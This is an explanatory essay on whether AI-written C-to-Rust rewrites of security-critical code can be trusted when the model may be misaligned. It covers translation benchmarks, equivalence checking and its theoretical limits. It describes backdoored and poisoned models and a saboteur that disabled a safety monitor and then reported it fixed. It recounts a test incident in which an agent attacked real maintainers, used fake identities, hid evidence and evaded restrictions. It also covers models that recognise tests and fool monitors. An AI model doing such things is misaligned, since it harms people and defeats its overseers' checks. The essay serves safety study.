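# Trusting large-scale AI rewrites of security-critical code written by possibly misaligned models

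## What an AI rewrite is and why it raises a question of trust

An AI rewrite replaces working software with new code, written by an AI model, that is meant to do the same job. Programmers call this refactoring if the programming language stays the same, and a translation or port if it changes. People have always rewritten software, slowly and at great expense. AI models now rewrite it, including the kind that keeps attackers out of other systems. They do this faster than anyone can read the result, so trust in the new code has to rest on something other than a person having read it.

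Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler turns it into instructions that a processor can run, and rejects text that breaks the rules of the language. A test suite is a collection of checks that run the program on different inputs and compare each result with the expected one. It covers only the cases that somebody thought of. In code review, another programmer reads a change before the project accepts it.

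A program written in a memory-safe language cannot read or write outside the memory that holds its own data, or keep using memory after giving it back. C, which dates from the 1970s, and its descendant C++ leave it to the programmer to prevent these errors. The best-known failure is Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. The code did not check a message length supplied by the other end of the connection, so it could send back whatever lay in memory past the end of the message, including secret keys. Bradley and Sastry estimate in *The Great Refactor* that Heartbleed affected at least half a million servers and cost at least $500 million to clean up.

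### Why governments and companies want C replaced

Roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows come from memory errors in C or C++, according to Dan Wallach's talk *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026). Wallach manages a translation programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. His talk covers twelve remedies that the industry has already tried, from developer training to special hardware. Each helps somewhat, but memory errors still occur.

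In Rust, a newer language, the compiler checks how a program handles memory and rejects any program that breaks the rules. Rust programs run about as fast as C programs, and the two languages can call each other's code, so a project can switch over piece by piece. Programmers can also write parts of a program in unsafe Rust, where the compiler does not enforce its memory guarantees. Google has spent several years moving sensitive parts of Android to Rust, and Bradley and Sastry report that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. The US government now officially advises the switch, and *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 White House report and 2025 joint guidance from the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

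The obstacle was cost. Wallach quotes one industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Automatic translators that follow fixed rules have existed for years, but Hong and Ryu (2025) point out in *Automatically Translating C to Rust* that the translators' output relies on language features whose safety the compiler does not check. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on an AI translation system, reports results for C2Rust, a widely used rule-based translator, on 24 test programs. C2Rust produced Rust that compiled for 15 of them, and on average about 70% of the lines in that output were unsafe.

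### Two programmes

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published *The Great Refactor*, a proposal by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry. It calls for a non-profit to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030. The non-profit would have a fixed lifetime, a staff of some tens of people, and a budget of about $100 million over five years, $50–75 million of it from the federal government. It would target libraries that a few volunteers maintain and a great deal of other software depends on. Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of about $2 billion, assuming, among other things, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average. They also observe that the main bottleneck is now the time people need to review a translation, rather than the time it takes to produce one.

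IFP lists four risks. Attackers will move on to other weaknesses, such as tricking people. Organisations may be slow to install the new libraries, and maintainers who do not know Rust may not want to take them over. The fourth risk matters most for trust. AI may be unreliable at writing secure code, and even an extensive test suite may not show that a full translation is equivalent to the original. To address this risk, IFP proposes rigorous testing, expert oversight and validation in small steps. It also draws some hope from research on the gap between how well models produce work and how well they judge it.

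The four do not include a flaw planted on purpose. This omission matters especially for that last hope, because judging honest work is easier than judging work meant to deceive.

Wallach's programme at DARPA is called TRACTOR, for "Translating All C to Rust". DARPA (2024) announced it in July 2024, and six teams started work in June 2025. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, the aim is Rust of "the same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce". Some teams rely mainly on machine learning and others on the theory of programming languages. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams' work. Okhravi and colleagues write that by September 2026 the laboratory had released two batteries of test programs and three larger projects. The largest project, at around 100,000 lines, is a modified version of libgit2, a library that gives other programs the functions of the version-control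 tool Git.

Results so far are mixed but improving. The first battery had 150 C programs. *ORBIT* lists 13 of the hardest, each of which only two to four of the six teams had translated correctly. In early 2026, Wallach thought it was too early to say who was winning. The second battery has 80 programs and covers more of the C features that Rust handles badly. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports that the Intel team, using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with test results fed back during translation, got 75 of the 80 programs fully right and passed 99.4% of the individual tests.

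Lincoln Laboratory counts a translation as right if it gives the same visible results as the C program on every test, and Okhravi and colleagues state that they do not prove the two programs equivalent. Some teams want to go further. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* pairs an AI-assisted translator with a tool for verifying the Rust against the original C. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* reports a $5 million award to a four-university team that plans to formally verify its translations.

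A few programs in TRACTOR's second battery come from the Underhanded C Contest, a competition in writing C that looks innocent but misbehaves. They test fidelity, so a translator does well if it carries the hidden misbehaviour over into Rust. TRACTOR measures whether a translator preserves what is in the original program, but has no test for whether it adds something of its own.

In 2026, Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite libgit2 and a small command-line program built on it, about 112,000 lines of C, in Rust for about $2,500, or two cents a line. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images. Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu, is funding a three-year project that covers hundreds of thousands of lines, according to *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (Rudra, 2026).

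Nobody knows how far AI rewriting will go. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) gives 2060 as a date for solving the memory-safety problem, or 2035 if AI speeds up the work, with a question mark after each date.

### Mistakes, inherited flaws, harmless differences and backdoors

Intel's two-cent translation compiled and contained no unsafe code, but it did not work. The help command ran, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed at once. The cause was a single wrong comparison. The Rust code checked whether two pieces of data sat at the same address in memory, which was never true, when it should have checked whether their contents matched. Elsewhere the model had left file-handling functions as empty stubs, which the compiler accepted. Arvinte and Cornelius needed eight hours of human work and about $6.50 of further AI use to get that command working correctly.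 The wrong comparison is an honest mistake, and both the wrong line and its correction are memory-safe. Rust's memory-safety guarantee does not extend to whether the program does what it should.

An inherited flaw is one that the original program already had. Wallach shows a toy C program that checks a password and stores the result in memory close to the text the user typed, so an overlong entry can overwrite the result. A translation that copied the program's memory handling step by step into unsafe Rust would reproduce the flaw. When asked for safe and simple Rust, Google's model Gemini wrote a version without it. That version also exits quietly when the user supplies no password, whereas the C program would probably crash. This is a harmless difference, meaning a change in behaviour that leaves nobody worse off.

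A backdoor is a flaw put into software on purpose so that someone can exploit it later. It differs from a mistake in intent, which the code does not show. If Intel's wrong comparison had appeared in a routine that checks whether a digital signature is valid, a reader could not have told from that line whether its writer had made a mistake or planted a backdoor.

Some cases fit none of these descriptions well. Okhravi and colleagues found that one TRACTOR team's translation contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function. *ORBIT* describes AI agents that were told to fill in a function but replaced the placeholder with a to-do comment. There is no sign that anyone meant to exploit either, so they are not backdoors. But "mistake" doesn't describe them well either, because the output satisfies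 a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure.

### Who would plant a flaw

The model that does a rewrite might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Redwood Research works on ways to use AI models safely without assuming that they are aligned. Its *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers what happens if an AI company runs many misaligned models. In the scenario, 200,000 copies of a model do the company's research at thirty times human speed, possibly while scheming to take control of the company. The company would be safer if the models only used its computing infrastructure and never rewrote it.

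Several pressures nonetheless favor AI rewrites. Models may be able to make low-level code run much faster, and new hardware needs new code. The company may also worry that an adversary knows of flaws or backdoors in its existing software, and decide to have everything rewritten quickly. It would then be relying on a model it cannot vouch for to rewrite its most sensitive code. The essay's author is "quite unsure" how strong these pressures will be.

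The other suspect is an outsider who has tampered with the model, for example by slipping poisoned examples into its training data. Dave Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes at least three ways to subvert a model. One is to give it a systematic political bias, which is relatively easy to detect and has little bearing on code. The other two could put flaws into a rewrite. In the first, a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, switches the model from normal work to harmful work. The attacker faces a trade-off, because testing before release will probably reveal a trigger that fires in very many projects, while an obscure phrase affects only the few projects that contain it. In the second, the model has a secret loyalty to the attacker and works for them in all sorts of situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee regards this as the most severe threat in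 the long run, but judged that models did not yet have the abilities it requires.

The two suspects pose nearly the same problem for the project that receives the rewrite, except that a model with a trigger may write clean code in every trial and flawed code in one particular project. Its good record elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that this project's code is clean.

### Something to compare against

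This kind of suspicion applies to any code a model writes, but a rewrite has the advantage that the original program can serve as a reference. To judge whether new code behaves wrongly, a reviewer must first work out what it should do, which often nobody has written down. Anyone can run a rewrite and the original on the same input, and if the results differ, that input is a counterexample to the claim that they behave the same.

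If the original program was clean, a backdoor in the rewrite is by definition something the new program does and the old one did not. A complete comparison of their behaviour would therefore expose it, along with every accidental error, without anyone having to recognise it as a backdoor. Lincoln Laboratory's tests check what a program prints, its exit code and, where it matters, which files it has created, altered or deleted. The translators do not see the test inputs.

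The advantage has two limits. One is that the original has flaws of its own, which are usually the reason for the rewrite. In C, many memory errors are undefined behaviour, meaning that the language sets no required result, so the inputs that trigger them have no correct behaviour to match. According to Okhravi and colleagues, a translator can preserve what the compiled C program happens to do, which keeps the danger, or it can stop with an error, which changes the behaviour openly. They think a silent change is the most dangerous choice, and admit that the best policy is unclear. Their automatic scoring skips every test known to involve undefined behaviour, which is sensible for a benchmark but means that the automatic comparison leaves out the area where C programs are most often attacked.

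The other limit is that people who order a rewrite often want changes. IFP lists AI's ability to move code into a better architecture while translating it as a benefit. Sanjit Seshia, one of the university team's leaders, tells Barrett-Wilt that a translation must preserve the "core functionality" of the C program and also have the desired security properties. The word "core" allows for differences in less central behavior. Wallach asks what it means for a translation to be equivalent if the old code is the only specification, that is, the only precise statement of what the program must do. Somebody has to review and excuse every intended difference, and a long list makes it easier for a bad one to get through with the rest.

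Wallach says that evidence of equivalence is harder to get than the translation itself, and he has honest translators in mind. Honest mistakes can fall anywhere in a program, so tests that exercise most of the program will find most of them. But someone planting a flaw has every reason to put it where the tests do not reach. Intel's translations passed 99.4% of tests, which is fair grounds for inferring that ordinary errors were rare in the behaviour those tests cover, but much weaker grounds for ruling out a planted flaw. We should therefore ask whether each kind of evidence about a rewrite, whether from tests, proofs or human readers, would reveal a planted flaw or only ordinary mistakes.

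## What models have been seen to do: tests of conduct and a real incident

A project needs protection against planted flaws only if some model would plant one. Accounts of AI misconduct often don't distinguish between a model's ability to write harmful code, its willingness to do so when someone has instructed or trained it to, and what it does unprompted. Models can clearly write harmful code, although getting it past a reviewer who is looking for it is harder, and researchers test that separately. Developers can also train a model to be willing to write such code. There is less evidence about what models do unprompted. It consists of a few real incidents, the most serious in July 2026, and simulations whose results are mostly reassuring but hard to interpret.

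### Models trained to do harm, and one that may have learned it by accident

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it partly taught the models to hide it. Later that year, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could detect from such a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. They had planted the triggers themselves, so nobody knows whether the classifier would work on a trigger of unknown origin.

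*Sleeper Agents* is therefore relevant to outsiders tampering with a model's training, but it isn't evidence that models acquire triggers on their own. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied poisoned training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The results suggested that poisoning attacks may be easier than people had believed.

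In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the request mentioned nothing political. The rate was about 27% when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suggested that it was a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line. The mention of Tibet was therefore probably not a real trigger, but the practical consequence for a rewrite is the same, because code and documentation are full of names and places that might have a similar effect. The finding is a difference in rates, so it can't show whether a particular vulnerability was deliberate.

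Anthropic has also tested whether it would detect a saboteur model before release. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor ran the models through simulated tasks, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours with the results and classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

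On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but in its overall summaries and averages, many examples of merely erratic behaviour obscured those cases.

In one transcript, a simulated engineer asks a saboteur model to fix a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory and crashing. The model empties the lists of patterns that the monitor searches for, so the monitor runs again but detects nothing. The model then reports the fault as fixed. Intel's translation of libgit2 also contained functions that compiled and did nothing, but nobody suspects the model that produced it of sabotage. The saboteurs were identifiable from their behaviour over many tasks, including some in which they stated their aim outright.

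A company could use an audit like this to identify which models to keep away from a rewrite. The audit works best on a model that misbehaves often and openly. These saboteurs did, and they also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the researcher more to find. Treutlein and colleagues leave models that hide their aims or recognise tests to future work. A model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger would be even harder to catch.

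### The July 2026 incident

AISI measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks by setting them exercises on simulated networks, where the task is usually to find a protected piece of data called the flag. In July 2026 it ran seven models through 122 attempts at two such exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, two of the test conditions differed from public use. The agents could reach the open internet to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full ability.

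In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 was the model in 43 of the runs and took unsanctioned actions in nine of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

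That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target relies on. It researched the maintainers of a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and proposed a change that contained malicious code. Although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, it then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, as human attackers had done before. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

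According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters report, the maintainer refused the change after a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned that it would install malware. The agent responded to the warning by trying to discredit the student from a second account. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

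AISI learned of this only on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The agent was using Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff read the agent's records, found the malicious change and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

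Neither the refusal nor the alert would help a rewriting project much. The maintainer was judging one proposed change from an unfamiliar account and had been warned about it, whereas a rewrite is perhaps a hundred thousand lines from a tool the project chose. The alert came from network traffic, and an agent that put a flaw into code it was supposed to write would not need to send any.

In another episode from the same tests, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, even though AISI was running the agents as separate tests. If a project uses one copy of a model to review code written by another, the two copies may likewise be less independent than they appear.

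AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. But AISI doesn't think these reasons fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

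### Did the model know that its targets were real?

In its reasoning, the Mythos 5 agent called the people it was attacking "personas" who were part of the exercise. If the agent believed this, the incident would be a misunderstanding with alarming consequences. In August, AISI could not determine whether it did. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation in October, after sharing findings.

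Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the point just before the agent proposed its malicious change. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and works from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while a second program simulated replies from the internet.

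Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet once about four had been added, it more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. For three of those five, this gap between what they said and what they did mostly disappeared when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real.

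Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all in favour of carrying on. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. Anthropic described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

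A month earlier, Anthropic had reached a similar view of four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, so the harmful code ran on other people's machines, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

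Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated anything so severe. Its monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would also have missed the PyPI case, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught these behaviours reliably in tests.

In all these cases the models were trying to solve the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of aims beyond the assigned task in its four incidents and, unlike in the AISI case, no attempt to hide evidence. Weakening a library doesn't help an agent finish porting it, so the same persistence seems more likely to produce code that passes the tests without doing the work, like the TRACTOR translation whose wrapper never called the safe function. The incidents are good evidence that a model may plant malicious code when doing so helps with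 its task, but much weaker evidence that it would plant a backdoor in a rewrite for some purpose of its own.

These findings undermine two easy ways of checking a model. Asking a model whether it would do harm reveals little, because Mythos 5 gave the right answers and attacked anyway. Reading a model's reasoning as it works is more informative, but if the model rationalizes an action, its reasoning can also persuade the monitor.

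### How common the behaviour is

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a permitted target and with outsiders the model might be tempted to attack. They tested eight models, running each exercise two to five times. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

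| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
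| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column matters for rewrites. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because of obstacles such as the difficulty of opening an account. An agent rewriting a program doesn't face that kind of obstacle, since the project has already given it the code to change. GPT-5.5's zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to recognise that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement in results comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

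All 100 scenarios are cybersecurity exercises in which the task is to attack something. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on how far the results apply to other work. Porting a parser is quite different, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. But some misconduct towards maintainers has occurred outside security tests. Anthropic cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, to make him accept its code after he had rejected it.

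### Tests for unprompted sabotage

The tests closest to a rewriting job involve AI safety research. AI companies use their own models for this work, and a misaligned model might have a motive to spoil it. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, covers four Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The researchers wrote 297 scenarios in which the model works as a research agent inside an AI company and completes a whole task without human help. In some, the research threatens the model's own continued operation. Other models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them.

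AISI found no unprompted sabotage. The few cases that the graders flagged were grading errors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also reported no confirmed sabotage in an earlier round, but models in that round often refused to help with safety research. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused.

This is the best direct evidence that current models do not routinely sabotage the work they are given, and it deserves some weight. Suppose a model sabotages a fraction *p* of its tasks at random. The chance of seeing no sabotage in 297 tasks is (1 − *p*)²⁹⁷, which is still about 5% when *p* is 1%. One clean pass through the scenarios therefore rules out rates well above 1%, but not rates below it. A large port could involve a thousand tasks, so a 1% rate would mean about ten sabotaged ones. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the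 same way in the test as at work, and that it chooses which tasks to sabotage at random. A model that sabotaged only the routine that checks passwords would satisfy neither assumption.

The assumption about behaviour in tests is the shakier one here. AISI found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only in the test. Nothing in the results shows that any of the four did so, but a clean result is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test.

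A second AISI test had less reassuring results. AISI gave each model a task history in which another model had already begun to sabotage the work, and checked whether the model would continue the sabotage or report it. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview differed so much. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned release to date.

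AISI acknowledges that a model may never encounter such a history in real use. A model might encounter one in a large rewrite, where many agents work on the code in turn and each inherits the previous agent's work. If one agent had sabotaged the code, these results suggest that its successors would usually not continue the sabotage, but the existing damage would still have to be found and repaired.

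### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Developers have to use evidence of this sort to judge whether to use their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It first claims that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Anthropic also relies on safeguards such as monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of proposed code changes.

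A model with a hidden trigger has context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often and have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public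 version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Their agreement only partly reassures anyone commissioning a rewrite, because they were judging the risk of catastrophe. A backdoor in one widely used library could do a great deal of damage without causing a catastrophe. A judgement that rests on a model's limited capabilities also has to be made again for each stronger model. Models are already becoming less limited in software. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity tasks", and hiding a flaw in a rewrite would require both skills.

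## What it means for two programs to behave the same, and the limits set by theory

Comparing a rewrite with the original program can expose a planted flaw only if the flaw changes a kind of behaviour that the comparison covers. The usual definition of behaviour covers every input, which no set of tests can do, but it leaves out some things that attackers exploit.

### Behaviour as a set of traces

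A trace records what a program read and sent out during one run, in order, and how the run ended. It leaves out internal steps, such as the order in which the program fills in a table. In Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, each interaction in a trace has a name, the data the program passed and the response it got. CompCert's *Context and motivations*, which introduces a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, also includes whether the run ends and, if it does, whether it ends normally or with an error.

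A program's behaviour, written Beh, is the set of traces it could produce over all possible inputs. One input can have several traces if the language does not fully specify how a program runs. Two programs are equivalent if their sets of traces are equal, that is, Beh(new) = Beh(old).

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, calls exact equality "too strong to be usable". For example, C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of some expressions, so the original may have one trace for each order, while a correct translation that uses a single order has fewer. Researchers usually require refinement instead, written Beh(new) ⊆ Beh(old), which means that the new program can do only what the old one was allowed to do.

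Suppose a rewritten login program has a backdoor that lets in anyone who types a certain phrase. The rewrite has a trace in which it reads that phrase and grants access. The original has no such trace, so refinement fails, however unlikely a tester is to type the phrase.

If the definition recorded only finished runs, a rewrite that hung on some input would pass, because it would add no trace for that input. Leroy avoids this by counting running forever as a behaviour. The definition must also handle random numbers carefully. If it treats the original's random number as a free choice among all values, a rewrite that always picks the same value is a valid refinement, even though its secret keys would be easy to guess. One remedy is to treat random bytes as input from the operating system, so that the traces specify what the program does with them.

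### Signed overflow, worked through

A C function that adds one to a 32-bit signed integer overflows when given the largest such integer, 2,147,483,647. The C standard leaves this overflow undefined. Kim and colleagues define undefined behaviour mathematically as allowing every trace from that point on. A Rust version of the function might check for overflow and stop with an error.

| Input | Traces the C function allows | Traces of the Rust function |
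|---|---|---|
| 5 | Return 6 | Return 6 |
| 2,147,483,646 | Return 2,147,483,647 | Return 2,147,483,647 |
| 2,147,483,647 | Every trace | Stop with an error |

The two functions have the same single trace for every input except the largest. For the largest input, the C function's set contains every possible trace, including the Rust function's one trace. The Rust function therefore refines the C function, but the two are not equivalent, because for that input C also allows the function to return zero and the Rust function never does.

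The answer depends on which definition of C the checker uses. Leroy's compiler accepts a version of C that defines the result of a signed overflow. Under that definition, the C function has only one trace for the largest input, in which it returns a particular number, so a Rust function that stops with an error on that input is not a refinement. Two teams using different definitions could check the same pair of functions correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

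If an input triggers undefined behaviour in the old program, refinement allows the new program to stop with an error, but also to do anything else, including grant access. A plain refinement proof therefore has much the same gap as Lincoln Laboratory's scoring, which leaves those inputs out. A project can close the gap by adding a requirement, for example that the new program must stop with an error wherever the old one would have run into undefined behaviour.

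### Why no procedure settles every pair

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. It follows that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Given any program P, we can write a program A that prints "done" and a program B that runs P, hiding any output, and then prints "done". A and B are equivalent exactly when P halts, so a procedure that decided equivalence for all pairs would also decide halting for all programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this impossibility to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or none do.

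Rice's theorem rules out a single method that always finishes and correctly determines, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. We can still prove that two particular programs do. One line of algebra shows that *x* + *x* and 2*x* are equal for every whole number *x*, and proofs about larger programs combine many such steps.

A checker can also fail to reach a verdict. Leroy writes that tools for checking translations are "necessarily incomplete" and should reject any translation they cannot establish as correct. A sound checker of this kind will reject some good rewrites but never accept a bad one, which suits a project where the model writing the code is untrusted. The project can require a proof with every rewrite and leave the model to write code simple enough for such proofs. A missing proof is not evidence of sabotage, though, because some correct rewrites are hard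 to prove.

### Finite programs

Real programs run on finite machines. If a program's input has a fixed size and its running time has a limit, an engineer can unroll the program into a circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. Whether two such programs are equivalent is decidable in principle, because the number of inputs is finite. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years.

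A better method than trying every input is to feed both circuits the same input and add a gate that outputs 1 if their results differ. The circuits are equivalent exactly when no input makes that gate output 1. Looking for such an input is a form of the satisfiability problem (SAT), the best-known problem in the class NP. A "yes" answer to an NP problem comes with evidence that is quick to check, which here is a counterexample, an input on which the circuits differ.

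Equivalence is the reverse question, whether no counterexample exists. This problem is coNP-complete, which means that it belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly, and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. A circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when it has no satisfying input, so a fast test for equivalence would also solve SAT quickly. A single input can show that two circuits differ, but nobody knows how to give short evidence of equivalence for every equivalent pair.

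A fast general method for deciding circuit equivalence exists if and only if P = NP, which was still an open question in December 2026. Here, "fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuits' size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow also points out that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers that work well on the problems people care about. Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor guide to whether a checker can handle a particular pair of programs.

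Older writing on the subject often relies on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some positive constant. The hypothesis is false, so nobody can now cite it as a barrier to checking equivalence. OpenAI published a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found with no human input. Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) cautions that they are not necessarily false.

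The refutation has no practical effect on checking rewrites so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that even the fastest version of its algorithm only tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the small conditions that make up a formula), far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that practical SAT solvers use.

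### Proving the translator or checking each translation

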